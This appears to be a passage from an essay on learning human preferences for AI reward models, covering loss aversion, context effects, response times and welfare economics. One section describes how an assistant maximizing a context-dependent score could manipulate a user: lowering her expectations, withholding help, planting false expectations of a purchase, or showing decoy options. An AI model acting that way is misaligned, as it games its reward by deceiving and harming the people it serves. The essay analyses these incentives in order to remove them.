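Log-odds usually fail the test when attention differs between pairs. In Xing's example, which has no defaults, A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The log-odds in the table are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5 for the three pairs.

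| Comparison | Reward difference | Attention | Actual share | Fitted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.1 | 52.5% | 48.4% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.05 | 52.5% | 56.6% |
| B over C | 1 | 0.5 | 62.2% | 58.2% |

The majority picks the better answer in every pair. But if all pairs are equally common, the reward model ranks B above A, with fitted scores of about 10/3 for B and 8/3 for A, in units of the smallest log-odds and with C at zero. B scores higher because raters clearly prefer it to C, while they miss most of A's larger advantage over C. This could happen if C contains an error that B points out and A merely avoids.

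The fitted scores again follow the Borda count, since B wins 54.9% of its comparisons on average and A only 52.5%. In the mug example, the Borda count caused trouble because owners and buyers chose differently, but here everyone may have identical values.

A developer could avoid this error by looking at the majorities instead of fitting scores, but only if there are no defaults. Xing proves that if each pair can have its own default, any rewards are consistent with any choice frequencies. Without defaults, the majorities show which answer in each pair is better, but not by how much. Rewards of 100, 1 and 0 fit the table as well as 2, 1 and 0 if attention is lower for the two pairs that include A. The sizes of these differences matter when an AI system has to decide whether a likely improvement is worth a small risk of a bad outcome.

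### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

Xing looked for cycles in 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena. Dropping ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs. Of the squared variation in the log-odds, 4.2% was cyclic, meaning that no set of scores for the models could reproduce it. Random noise also creates some cycles, so Xing simulated votes from the best-fitting scores 2,000 times. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in the simulations, and noise alone would produce a share of at least 4.2% less than 1% of the time (p = 0.008).

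The votes therefore contain more cycles than a single score per model allows, but the effect is tiny. Using scores loses about 0.0013 bits of information per vote, out of a possible one bit, after a rough correction for noise. No individual cycle stood out. Counting ties as half a win for each side weakened the result (p = 0.06), and it was no longer significant when Xing also included pairs with few votes.

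The test also can't identify what causes the cycles. Arena combines votes from many people on many prompts, and people with different but fixed tastes can produce cycles together. Bakshi and colleagues found that Arena votes between near-copies were unusually decisive. This doesn't obviously fit limited attention, since near-copies should be hard to tell apart.

### What a third option reveals

Differences in taste are hard to detect from comparisons between two options. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) study a model in which each person has fixed utilities that may be correlated across the population. For instance, people who like one spy film may tend to like another. They prove that such comparisons cannot reveal these correlations, even with unlimited data.

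Suppose three films are equally popular, so votes between any two split evenly. If tastes for the films are unrelated, each gets a third of the votes when people choose from all three. If two are spy films that appeal to the same people almost equally, the third film gets nearly half the votes and the spy films get about a quarter each. Pairwise votes are the same in both cases, but Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that choices from menus of three are enough to recover the average utilities and all the correlations, apart from an arbitrary zero point and scale.

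Menus of three can also help separate tastes from context effects. If adding a film raises another film's share of all votes, the result violates regularity, and differences in taste don't fully explain it. But the developer needs a model that allows for correlations, because fitting the ordinary logit model to larger menus causes the vote-splitting errors that Xu, Dong and colleagues warned about.

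In one simulation with strongly correlated tastes, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues used each model to predict a person's choice between two options from her ranking of four others. The model trained on menus of three was right 79% of the time, while the same model trained on pairs was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. On real data about sushi, films and jokes, training on menus of three also beat training on pairs, but it improved little on the ordinary logit model. Compared with logit, accuracy rose from 66% to 68% for one set of sushi rankings and did not rise for most of the film data.

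The correlations can still matter for deciding what to offer. If a menu has room for two kinds of sushi, the logit model picks fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, the two with the highest average utility. The correlated model replaces one of them with sea urchin, which divides opinion but appeals to people who don't care for tuna, so more people find a favourite on the menu.

### Assuming a model of choice

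Labels can reveal values if the developer already knows how context affects choices. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, tested this with a simulated robot moving among pedestrians. Each action could have several outcomes, which differed in features such as progress towards the goal and number of collisions. Simulated users compared actions according to either expected utility or prospect theory. One learning method assumed expected utility, and another assumed prospect theory and estimated its parameters along with the reward.

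Each method chose better actions when its assumption about the users was true. When users followed prospect theory, the expected-utility method continued to make worse choices than the prospect-theory method even as it received more labels. When users maximized expected utility, prospect theory's extra parameters only made learning less efficient. The users were simulated, so the experiment shows how a wrong assumption can worsen a method's performance, but not which assumption is true of people.

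Assuming the wrong choice model distorts the estimated reward in a predictable way. The more extreme of the two prospect-theory users gives a 1% chance of a collision a weight of about 12%. A method that assumes expected utility would overestimate how bad a collision is to her by a factor of roughly 12, even without loss aversion. She gives a 50% chance a weight of only 43%, so at those odds the same estimate would predict far more caution than she shows. A developer should therefore be able to detect the error by checking whether the estimated reward changes with the odds.

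The right model also needs suitable data. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), which fits prospect theory to language models' choices, notes that choices among losses alone cannot separate loss aversion (λ) from how decisive the chooser is.

De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues tried this approach on real choices in *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities*. In their cognitive model, a person has fixed utilities but perceives them with error. She also compares options attribute by attribute, again with error, and uses the comparisons to improve her estimates. Noticing that mug B beats the decoy D gives her evidence that B is good, so adding D can make her more likely to choose B although her utilities have not changed. In a rival model, the weight on each attribute depends on the menu's average attributes. The table shows how much each model reduced prediction error compared with the Bradley-Terry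 model.

| Choices | Cognitive model | Shifting weights | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 6.5% | 3.5% | 6.5% |
| Voting districts | 1.8% | 3.7% | 4.5% |
| Cars | 1.2% | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| Rental properties | 3.1% | 2.9% | 4.4% |

Allowing for context helped every time, but neither explanation of the context effects was always better. This is a problem for anyone who wants the utilities and not just good predictions, because two models can predict the rental choices about equally well and still imply different utilities for the people who made them.

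### Varying the context by experiment

A developer can measure the size of a context effect by assigning contexts at random. For example, when annotators tend to favour whichever answer they see first, the developer can show each pair in both orders and average the log-odds of choosing a given answer. If coming first always adds the same amount to an answer's log-odds, the bias cancels out and only the effect of the answers themselves remains.

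The same calculation works for the mug. The average of 15 − 2p and 10 − 3p is 12.5 − 2.5p, which is zero at 5 dollars, the mug's consumption utility. But using the average this way assumes that ownership doesn't change what the mug is worth to someone, and the experiment can't test that. Everyone agrees that an answer's position is not part of its value, but the effect of ownership on a mug's value is disputed. If parting with the mug would really hurt, 5 dollars is too little compensation for an owner. Random assignment lets us measure how far ownership shifts choices, but not determine which choices are distorted.

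The experiment also has to include contexts that produce an effect. Two of the data sets De Peuter and colleagues used were designed to do this. In the hotel study, each participant chose from one of six menus built to provoke the attraction, compromise or similarity effect. In the rental study, each participant ranked many sets of three properties, chosen to cover the full range of context effects, so the researchers could fit a separate model to each person. Ordinary preference data may contain few such menus. Context effects also vary with how options are displayed, so a correction measured in one layout may fail in another, and a developer would have to repeat the experiment in the new layout to find out.

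### Recording response times

People usually decide faster when their preference is stronger, so response times may help to separate a weak preference from other causes of an even split. In the drift-diffusion model, a standard account in psychology, evidence for each option builds up noisily until it reaches a threshold. If v is the difference in utility, which sets the average speed of this process, and b is the threshold, then

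probability of choosing the better option = 1 / (1 + e^(−2bv))
average time = (b/v) × tanh(bv)

Choices alone reveal only the product of the strength of preference, v, and the decision threshold, b. For example, a person with v = 0.5 and b = 1 and a person with v = 1 and b = 0.5 both choose the better option 73% of the time. The second person answers four times as fast on average, so response times can distinguish the two.

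*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to find a population's average utility from anonymous labels, even if each person gives only one. Suppose 60% of people prefer A by 0.5 and 40% prefer B by 1. With a threshold of 2, A wins 54% of the votes although B has the higher average utility. B's supporters decide faster, taking 1.9 seconds on average compared with 3.0 for A's. Echenique and colleagues prove that, with enough data, weighting each choice by a function of its response time recovers the true average. Nobody has to know the threshold in advance, but it must be the same for everyone.

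The method was tested on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and 10 dollars later. Its overall scale is not comparable with the standard method's, so the test compared only the relative weights on money and delay. With 5,000 choices, the estimate from choices and response times pointed about 3.6 degrees away from the average of the participants' individual estimates. The standard method, which uses choices alone, was already close, at about 6.5 degrees.

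Related work reaches similar conclusions under similar assumptions. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) shows that binary labels are not always enough for a model to adapt to a new person's reward, and that adding response times solves the problem if people follow the drift-diffusion model. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) combines choices and response times to learn linear utilities faster. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) extends the approach to neural networks and is designed to keep small errors in modelling response times from biasing the reward estimate.

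A task with a known right answer provides evidence that response times contain information missing from choices. Xing analysed 31,854 decisions by 25 people about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was, whereas the response time carried 0.035 bits about how much closer it was. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The same difference affected some people's choices six times as strongly as others', which is a reason to doubt that everyone has the same threshold.

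Response times have been less useful for judging text. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that compares times only within a group, such as one annotator's answers, so that slow readers don't appear to have weak preferences. In simulations, it matched the standard method with 61 to 83% of the data. But response times did not help on real comparisons of chatbot answers by 227 annotators. The annotators also had to rate each answer and justify their choices, which may have hidden any link between time and strength of preference. Agreement between annotators was a better signal, and raised accuracy on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points.

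Kaufmann and colleagues check for this failure by training the same model with random rankings of preference strength. If rankings based on real response times do no better, the times are not measuring strength. This check could miss a more serious error. An annotator who skims both answers and always picks the longer one will be fast and consistent, so a method based on the drift-diffusion model will estimate a strong preference for length.

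### Changing how people answer

Developers can try to get people to answer as a preference model assumes, instead of fitting the model to people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a game in which a vehicle collects points on its way to a goal. They taught participants how many points everything was worth and asked them to compare pairs of short paths. One preference model assumes that people favour the path that earns more points. Another assumes that they favour the path with better decisions, so they may prefer one that heads straight for the goal to one that stops for coins.

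When the researchers displayed the relevant score next to each path, participants' answers moved towards the intended model. This shows only that people can be influenced, because a developer who could display the score would already know the reward. Training participants to calculate the score themselves also worked, with 10 people in each group. But training them to count points made the learned reward worse, even though their answers fitted the model better. The researchers attribute this to an identification problem in that model.

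Training did not always carry over to a new game. Participants who had learned to count points still did so, but those who had learned to judge decisions fitted the model of that strategy no better than untrained participants did. They also reported more difficulty concentrating, so the researchers suspect fatigue.

Changing the question is much easier. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" shifted answers slightly but significantly towards counting points. In a version of the game with random events, the researchers asked which path people would prefer to start with, hoping they would consider both the points earned and the prospects at the end. The only significant shift was instead towards judging the quality of decisions.

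The researchers noticed these failures because they had set the true rewards themselves and could check what a system would do with the learned ones. Someone who trains mug owners to answer as if they had never owned the mug has no such check. The owners' answers would fit a single ranking better whether the training had removed a bias or taught them to ignore something they care about.

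## Deciding which part of the function an AI system should optimize

Suppose a developer has overcome these problems and can predict what the mug owner would choose in every context. The developer builds an AI agent to buy and sell on her behalf, and someone offers the agent 6 dollars for her mug. As its owner, she would refuse, but if she had never owned it, she would choose 6 dollars over the mug. Both predictions are correct, and the agent has to decide which one to act on.

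### Counting gain-loss utility or leaving it out

The agent could count her gains and losses as part of her welfare. Selling for 6 dollars adds 1 to her consumption utility, but the gain of 6 does not make up for a loss that counts for 10, so the sale leaves her 3 worse off. If the agent counts only consumption utility, the sale leaves her 1 better off. Reck and Seibold (2023), in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, express the choice as

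welfare = consumption utility + π × gain-loss utility

where π is 1 for someone who regards reference dependence as a genuine preference and 0 for someone who regards it as a bias. They treat π as a normative judgement that whoever is assessing welfare has to make.

The main reason to set π to 1 is that losses may actually hurt. But if the hurt fades within days, her refusal to sell may give it too much weight. Some economists therefore set π to 0. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, describes how Bleichrodt and colleagues fitted prospect theory to people's choices, removed loss aversion and probability weighting as biases, and measured welfare with the expected utility model that remained. The same method would value the mug at 5 dollars whoever held it, and the agent would sell.

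### Acting only where the contexts agree

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, avoid choosing between these values. They say that a person unambiguously chooses x over y if she never chooses y when x is available, whatever the frame. The mug is then better for her than any sum below 3.33 dollars and worse than any sum above 7.50. Sums in between are unranked, because she takes the mug in one context and the money in the other. If her λ were 1.2 instead of 2, the unranked range would shrink to between 4.55 and 5.50. Bernheim and Rangel prove that small departures from standard theory always have small effects of this kind, that the relation never cycles, and that any other criterion that never contradicts a person's choices ranks fewer options.

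An agent still has to decide whether to trade when the offer is 6 dollars. If it treats "unranked" as permission to trade, it could sell her mug for 4 dollars and buy it back for 7. Neither trade is unambiguously bad for her, but she ends up with the same mug and 3 dollars less. The agent can avoid this by trading only when she would agree in every context. It will then never sell her mug for less than 7.50 or buy her one for more than 3.33, so a rule meant to be neutral about ownership makes it behave exactly like a loss-averse owner or buyer.

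The rule also requires a decision about what counts as context. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if someone else made the choice. A red car is still red if a planner picks it, so colour belongs to the option. The moment when a person chooses does not carry over to a planner in the same way, so it belongs to the context. Ownership is harder to classify. Bernheim and Rangel include the labelling of an option as the status quo among their typical examples of context, but a woman whose agent sells her mug has still lost it.

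The unranked range narrows if some choices are excluded. Bernheim and Rangel would exclude choices that people make while misunderstanding their options, such as an American visitor's decision to step into a London street after looking only to the left. An agent could therefore ignore a selling price from someone who misunderstood how the experiment worked, as Plott and Zeiler suspected many people did, but not one from an owner who understands the experiment and still wants 7.50. Asking her which of her two prices to respect would not help, because she has to answer as an owner or as a non-owner, and Bernheim and Rangel point out that a choice between choices is just another choice, with no more authority than the others.

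In practice, the ambiguity may often be small. *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics* applied two criteria of this type to standard data from laboratories and shops, and found that the criteria usually left little doubt about what a person should get from each menu. A mug that the same person values at 3.33 and at 7.50 is a harder case.

Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, make the stronger assumption that a person has one underlying ranking, which some cognitive process distorts into the different rankings she displays in different circumstances. An analyst who knows the process can infer the underlying ranking from the ones she displays. For the mug, the underlying valuation is 3.33 if only owners' valuations are distorted and 7.50 if only buyers' are. This method can give a precise answer where Bernheim and Rangel's gives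 a range, but the extra precision comes entirely from the theory of the distortion.

### Whether a context-free preference lies underneath

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, doubt that there are underlying preferences to recover from people's choices. They cite a version of the mug experiment in which the median student valued a mug at $7.12 when selling it but at $3.12 when choosing between the mug and money. Being told that you already own a mug seems a poor reason to value it twice as much, but this doesn't establish whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

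Infante and colleagues argue that economists who try to correct context-dependent choices picture each person as a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, and try to recover what the inner agent wants. Nobody has given a psychological account of how this inner agent reasons. To test the idea, Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who is Joe with unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If those facts don't determine which is better for him, he makes no error of reasoning by taking whichever is at the front. Removing Joe's mistakes may therefore leave his choices just as dependent on context.

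Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. Someone who pays more than necessary for identical electricity has misread a complicated tariff, and she clearly prefers to pay less. There is no such external standard for judging how much someone should value the mug.

A defender of purified preferences can reply that they don't require an inner agent. They might just be the preferences a person would have if her preferences were consistent, however she came to have them. This avoids the psychological objection but doesn't settle what the mug is worth to her, since 3.33, 5 and 7.50 are all consistent valuations if she sticks to one of them. Better information wouldn't settle it either, because she already knows everything about her mug. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* answers the objection about inner agents on behalf of theories based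 on informed preferences, but it doesn't remove this problem. Thoma (2026) argues in *The precision fallacy* that purification is futile, and points out that standard models attribute precise attitudes to people whose real attitudes are often fuzzy. The mug may therefore not be worth any exact sum to its owner.

In her 2021 paper, Thoma argues that Bernheim and Rangel's approach survives the critique because it discards only clear mistakes and leaves genuine conflicts unresolved. Sugden replies, in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, that even deciding what is a mistake can be contentious. In an experiment by Bernheim and two colleagues, people valued the same investment differently depending on whether they saw its final payout or its rate of return. The researchers treated the valuation based on the payout as correct for anyone who misunderstood compound interest.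 Sugden objects that the two descriptions are like two languages, and neither is more correct. The researchers seem to have the better case, since someone who can't work out compound interest will often be wrong about how much money she will get. But the mug owner has no similar misunderstanding to correct, so Thoma's defence still leaves the mug owner with a range of prices and no ranking, as Bernheim and Rangel's approach did.

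Sugden's alternative is to value people's opportunities instead of the options they end up with. A 30-year-old choosing a pension doesn't know what she will want at 70, but she can see that a bigger pension is better because she will be able to do more with it. An agent that followed this principle would relay the 6-dollar offer to the mug's owner and let her decide. This seems right whenever there is time to ask. But Thoma points out that the principle ranks two sets of options only if one contains everything in the other. If the agent has to choose between leaving the owner with the mug and leaving her with 6 dollars, the principle gives no guidance.

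### Raising the score by changing the context

So far the agent has taken the context as given. But an AI system can change what people expect by talking to them, and can change the menu by choosing which options to present. If its score depends on the context, it may be able to raise the score without giving people anything more.

Suppose an assistant can get someone a free mug, and its score is her total utility, with the usual parameters.

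| | She gets the mug | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| She expected it | 5 | −10 |
| She didn't expect it | 10 | 0 |

Whether or not she gets the mug, the score is higher if she didn't expect it. An assistant that maximizes this score should therefore lower her expectations first. It may also stop helping. Suppose fetching the mug subtracts 12 points from the score. If she expects the mug and the assistant cannot change that, fetching it scores −7 and not fetching it scores −10, so the assistant fetches it. If it can persuade her to expect nothing, it does better by leaving the mug in the shop, which scores 0.

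Human planners can also be tempted to raise welfare by moving people's reference points. Reck and Seibold study Germany's normal retirement age, at which many people retire even when they have no financial reason to. If people dislike having less leisure than the official age would give them, raising that age lowers their reference point for leisure. In the simplest model of loss aversion, this always increases welfare. With π at 1, welfare rises because people compare their retirement with a less generous standard, and with π at 0, it rises because they stop retiring too early. Taken literally, the model implies that the government should set the retirement age as high as possible, but Reck and Seibold don't recommend this. If people also compare their spending with a reference point, a very high retirement age can reduce welfare, and people might not find it credible. The published version,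 Reck and Seibold (2026), reports gains only from local increases.

An assistant could also raise the score by convincing someone that she is about to spend 12 dollars on a mug, and then letting her refuse. By the formula for a buyer with expectations, she feels a gain of 12 for the money she keeps and a loss of 10 for the mug she doesn't get. The score rises by 2, although she has only what she started with. This works only if her expectations are wrong. If she foresees what will happen, and there is no uncertainty, her gains and losses are zero. Her defence is therefore to predict what the assistant will do, which is hard because it has far more practice at the exchange than she does.

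A shop assistant can also raise the score by changing the menu. In the simplified Tversky and Simonson model, adding the inferior mug D raised the value of mug B by 0.7. If the score is the value of whatever she picks, displaying D adds 0.7 even though she still takes home mug B. Ten such decoys would add 7, which is more than the mug is worth. Sugden's criterion would not prevent this, because it counts a longer menu as more opportunity. It also would not stop the assistant from lowering her expectations, since that leaves her options unchanged.

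A developer can't tell from ordinary choices which of these tricks a learned reward will encourage, because those choices reveal only the difference between the two scores in each row of the table. Adding 10 to both scores in the first row, for example, would make them 15 and 0 without changing any predicted choice. But the assistant would then score 15 for delivering a mug that she expected and only 10 for a surprise, so it would raise her hopes instead of lowering them. To compare the rows, the developer needs choices between contexts, such as whether she would want to know about the mug in advance. Kőszegi and Rabin's combination of early and surprise decisions provides such evidence, but pairs of chatbot answers normally do not.

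### How far wording already changes decisions

Current language models affect decisions through their wording even when nobody has asked them to persuade. For *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) recruited 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience. The participants answered questions from the US medical licensing examination, read a language model's analysis of each question, and could then change their answers. The analyses raised overall accuracy from 45.7% to 57.5%, but in an average of 2.81% of cases, people gave up a correct answer for a wrong one.

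Participants who started with the right answer switched to a wrong one 5.6% of the time even when the model was also right, compared with 10.3% when the model was wrong. One participant had correctly judged that a patient with earwax and good hearing was no cause for concern, but changed the answer after the analysis raised the possibility of undiagnosed hearing loss. Cheng and colleagues read this as loss aversion.

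The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because no group saw the same facts in neutral language and some people would probably have changed their minds on a second look anyway. Cheng and colleagues hold the information fixed in a later test, but the decision-makers are language models imitating people. The study is better evidence that a correct analysis can mislead than of how often framing is the reason. The harm is also easy to identify because an examination question has a right answer, whereas there would be no right answer to check against if an assistant's wording led someone to sell her mug for 5 dollars.

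Asking the mug's owner afterwards might not reveal a problem either. *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* (Collins, 2018) quotes Cass Sunstein's example of Mary, who is content with a cheap health plan if it is the default, but would be equally content with a different plan if that were the default. Likewise, an owner who has come to expect a sale will accept 4 dollars for her mug without regret. A system that sets the context and then asks for approval can get approval for either outcome.

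### Three ways to remove the incentive

A developer could score the assistant by the expectations the person had at the start, by a fixed reference context, or by her current expectations with a penalty for changing them. The table compares these three methods in two cases where the person arrives expecting a free mug. In the first case, fetching the mug takes 12 points off the score. In the second, the shop has run out of mugs, and the assistant can either warn her or let her find out. The fixed reference context counts only consumption utility, and the penalty for persuading her to expect nothing is 8 points.

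| Scored by | Fetching costs 12 | The shop has run out |
|---|---|---|
| Current expectations | Talks her out of it and doesn't fetch it | Warns her |
| Initial expectations | Fetches it | Has no reason to warn her |
| Consumption utility | Doesn't fetch it | Has no reason to warn her |
| Current expectations with a penalty | Fetches it | Warns her |

If an assistant scores outcomes against a person's initial expectations, it can't raise its score by lowering her expectations later. But the score then depends heavily on when the assistant starts. An assistant that starts the day after she is given a mug will always treat her as the mug's owner, even long after she has stopped caring about it. The assistant also can't raise its score by kindly warning her of a disappointment, because the score doesn't change with her expectations.

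Consumption utility has the advantage that no change in context can affect it directly. But the developer has to decide that the neutral value is the right one, which again requires the judgement about π. The score also treats withholding a promised gift as no worse than withholding one that nobody mentioned. And the assistant can still steer her by changing the context. If a mug costs 4 dollars, buying it adds 1 to her consumption utility, but she will refuse if she expects not to buy it. The assistant can change her mind by convincing her that there is at least a 22% chance she will buy it. Her expectations can change even though the score holds the context fixed, and the same problem arises when the score uses her initial expectations.

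The penalty does best in the table, but only because its size suits these numbers. If it were above 10, the assistant would not warn her that the shop had run out. With a penalty of 8, the assistant would again talk her out of the mug if fetching it cost 14. The penalty is also the same for a true warning and a false one, since both lower her expectations by the same amount. Exempting true statements would help with lies but not with an accurate analysis that stresses the wrong detail.

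A penalty on influence also needs a baseline for what counts as no influence. Infante and colleagues describe Sunstein and Thaler as arguing that a cafeteria has to put some food at the front. Similarly, an assistant has to list its options in some order and either say something or stay silent. The baseline could be a random order or what a person would have expected without the assistant. A random order is easy to arrange for menus, but nobody can observe what she would have expected, so the developer would have to estimate it with another model of her, which could be wrong in the same ways as the first.

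When expectations set the reference point, the most defensible rule is probably to let it change with events the assistant had no part in, but not with anything the assistant says or does. The developer has to separate the two, and the assistant still has an incentive to steer the user's choices. Asking the user to make the important decisions herself would reduce that incentive only if the assistant gains nothing from her answer.

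### What a proxy can miss

A learned reward is a proxy for what someone prefers. If her preference is a disposition to choose, the proxy is wrong whenever it mispredicts her choice in some context, even one she will never meet. A reward that ranks the mug between 5 and 6 dollars for everyone mispredicts the choices of both owners and buyers. Training a system to maximize the reward makes such errors more likely to matter, because the system searches for contexts with high scores. A shelf with ten decoys may score very well partly because no annotator ever saw such a shelf. There is still a fact about what the shopper would choose from it, and the proxy may be wrong about that choice.

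A reward function that predicted a person's choices in every context would capture her whole disposition to choose. An AI system that optimized it could still harm her by creating contexts in which she chooses badly. On the dispositional account, which treats preferences as dispositions to choose, the system would be wrong about her welfare but not about her preferences. A mentalist, who treats preferences as states of mind, could say that the system had also missed a preference that her choices failed to express.

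Which part to optimize is less clear when the system changes how a user chooses. Suppose an assistant shows her large possible gains and small possible losses for months, and she becomes more cautious about losses, as Walasek and Stewart's theory predicts. If her preference was the loss-aversion parameter λ she started with, a reward updated to fit her latest choices no longer represents it. If her preference is the whole function, which takes her history as an input, it hasn't changed.
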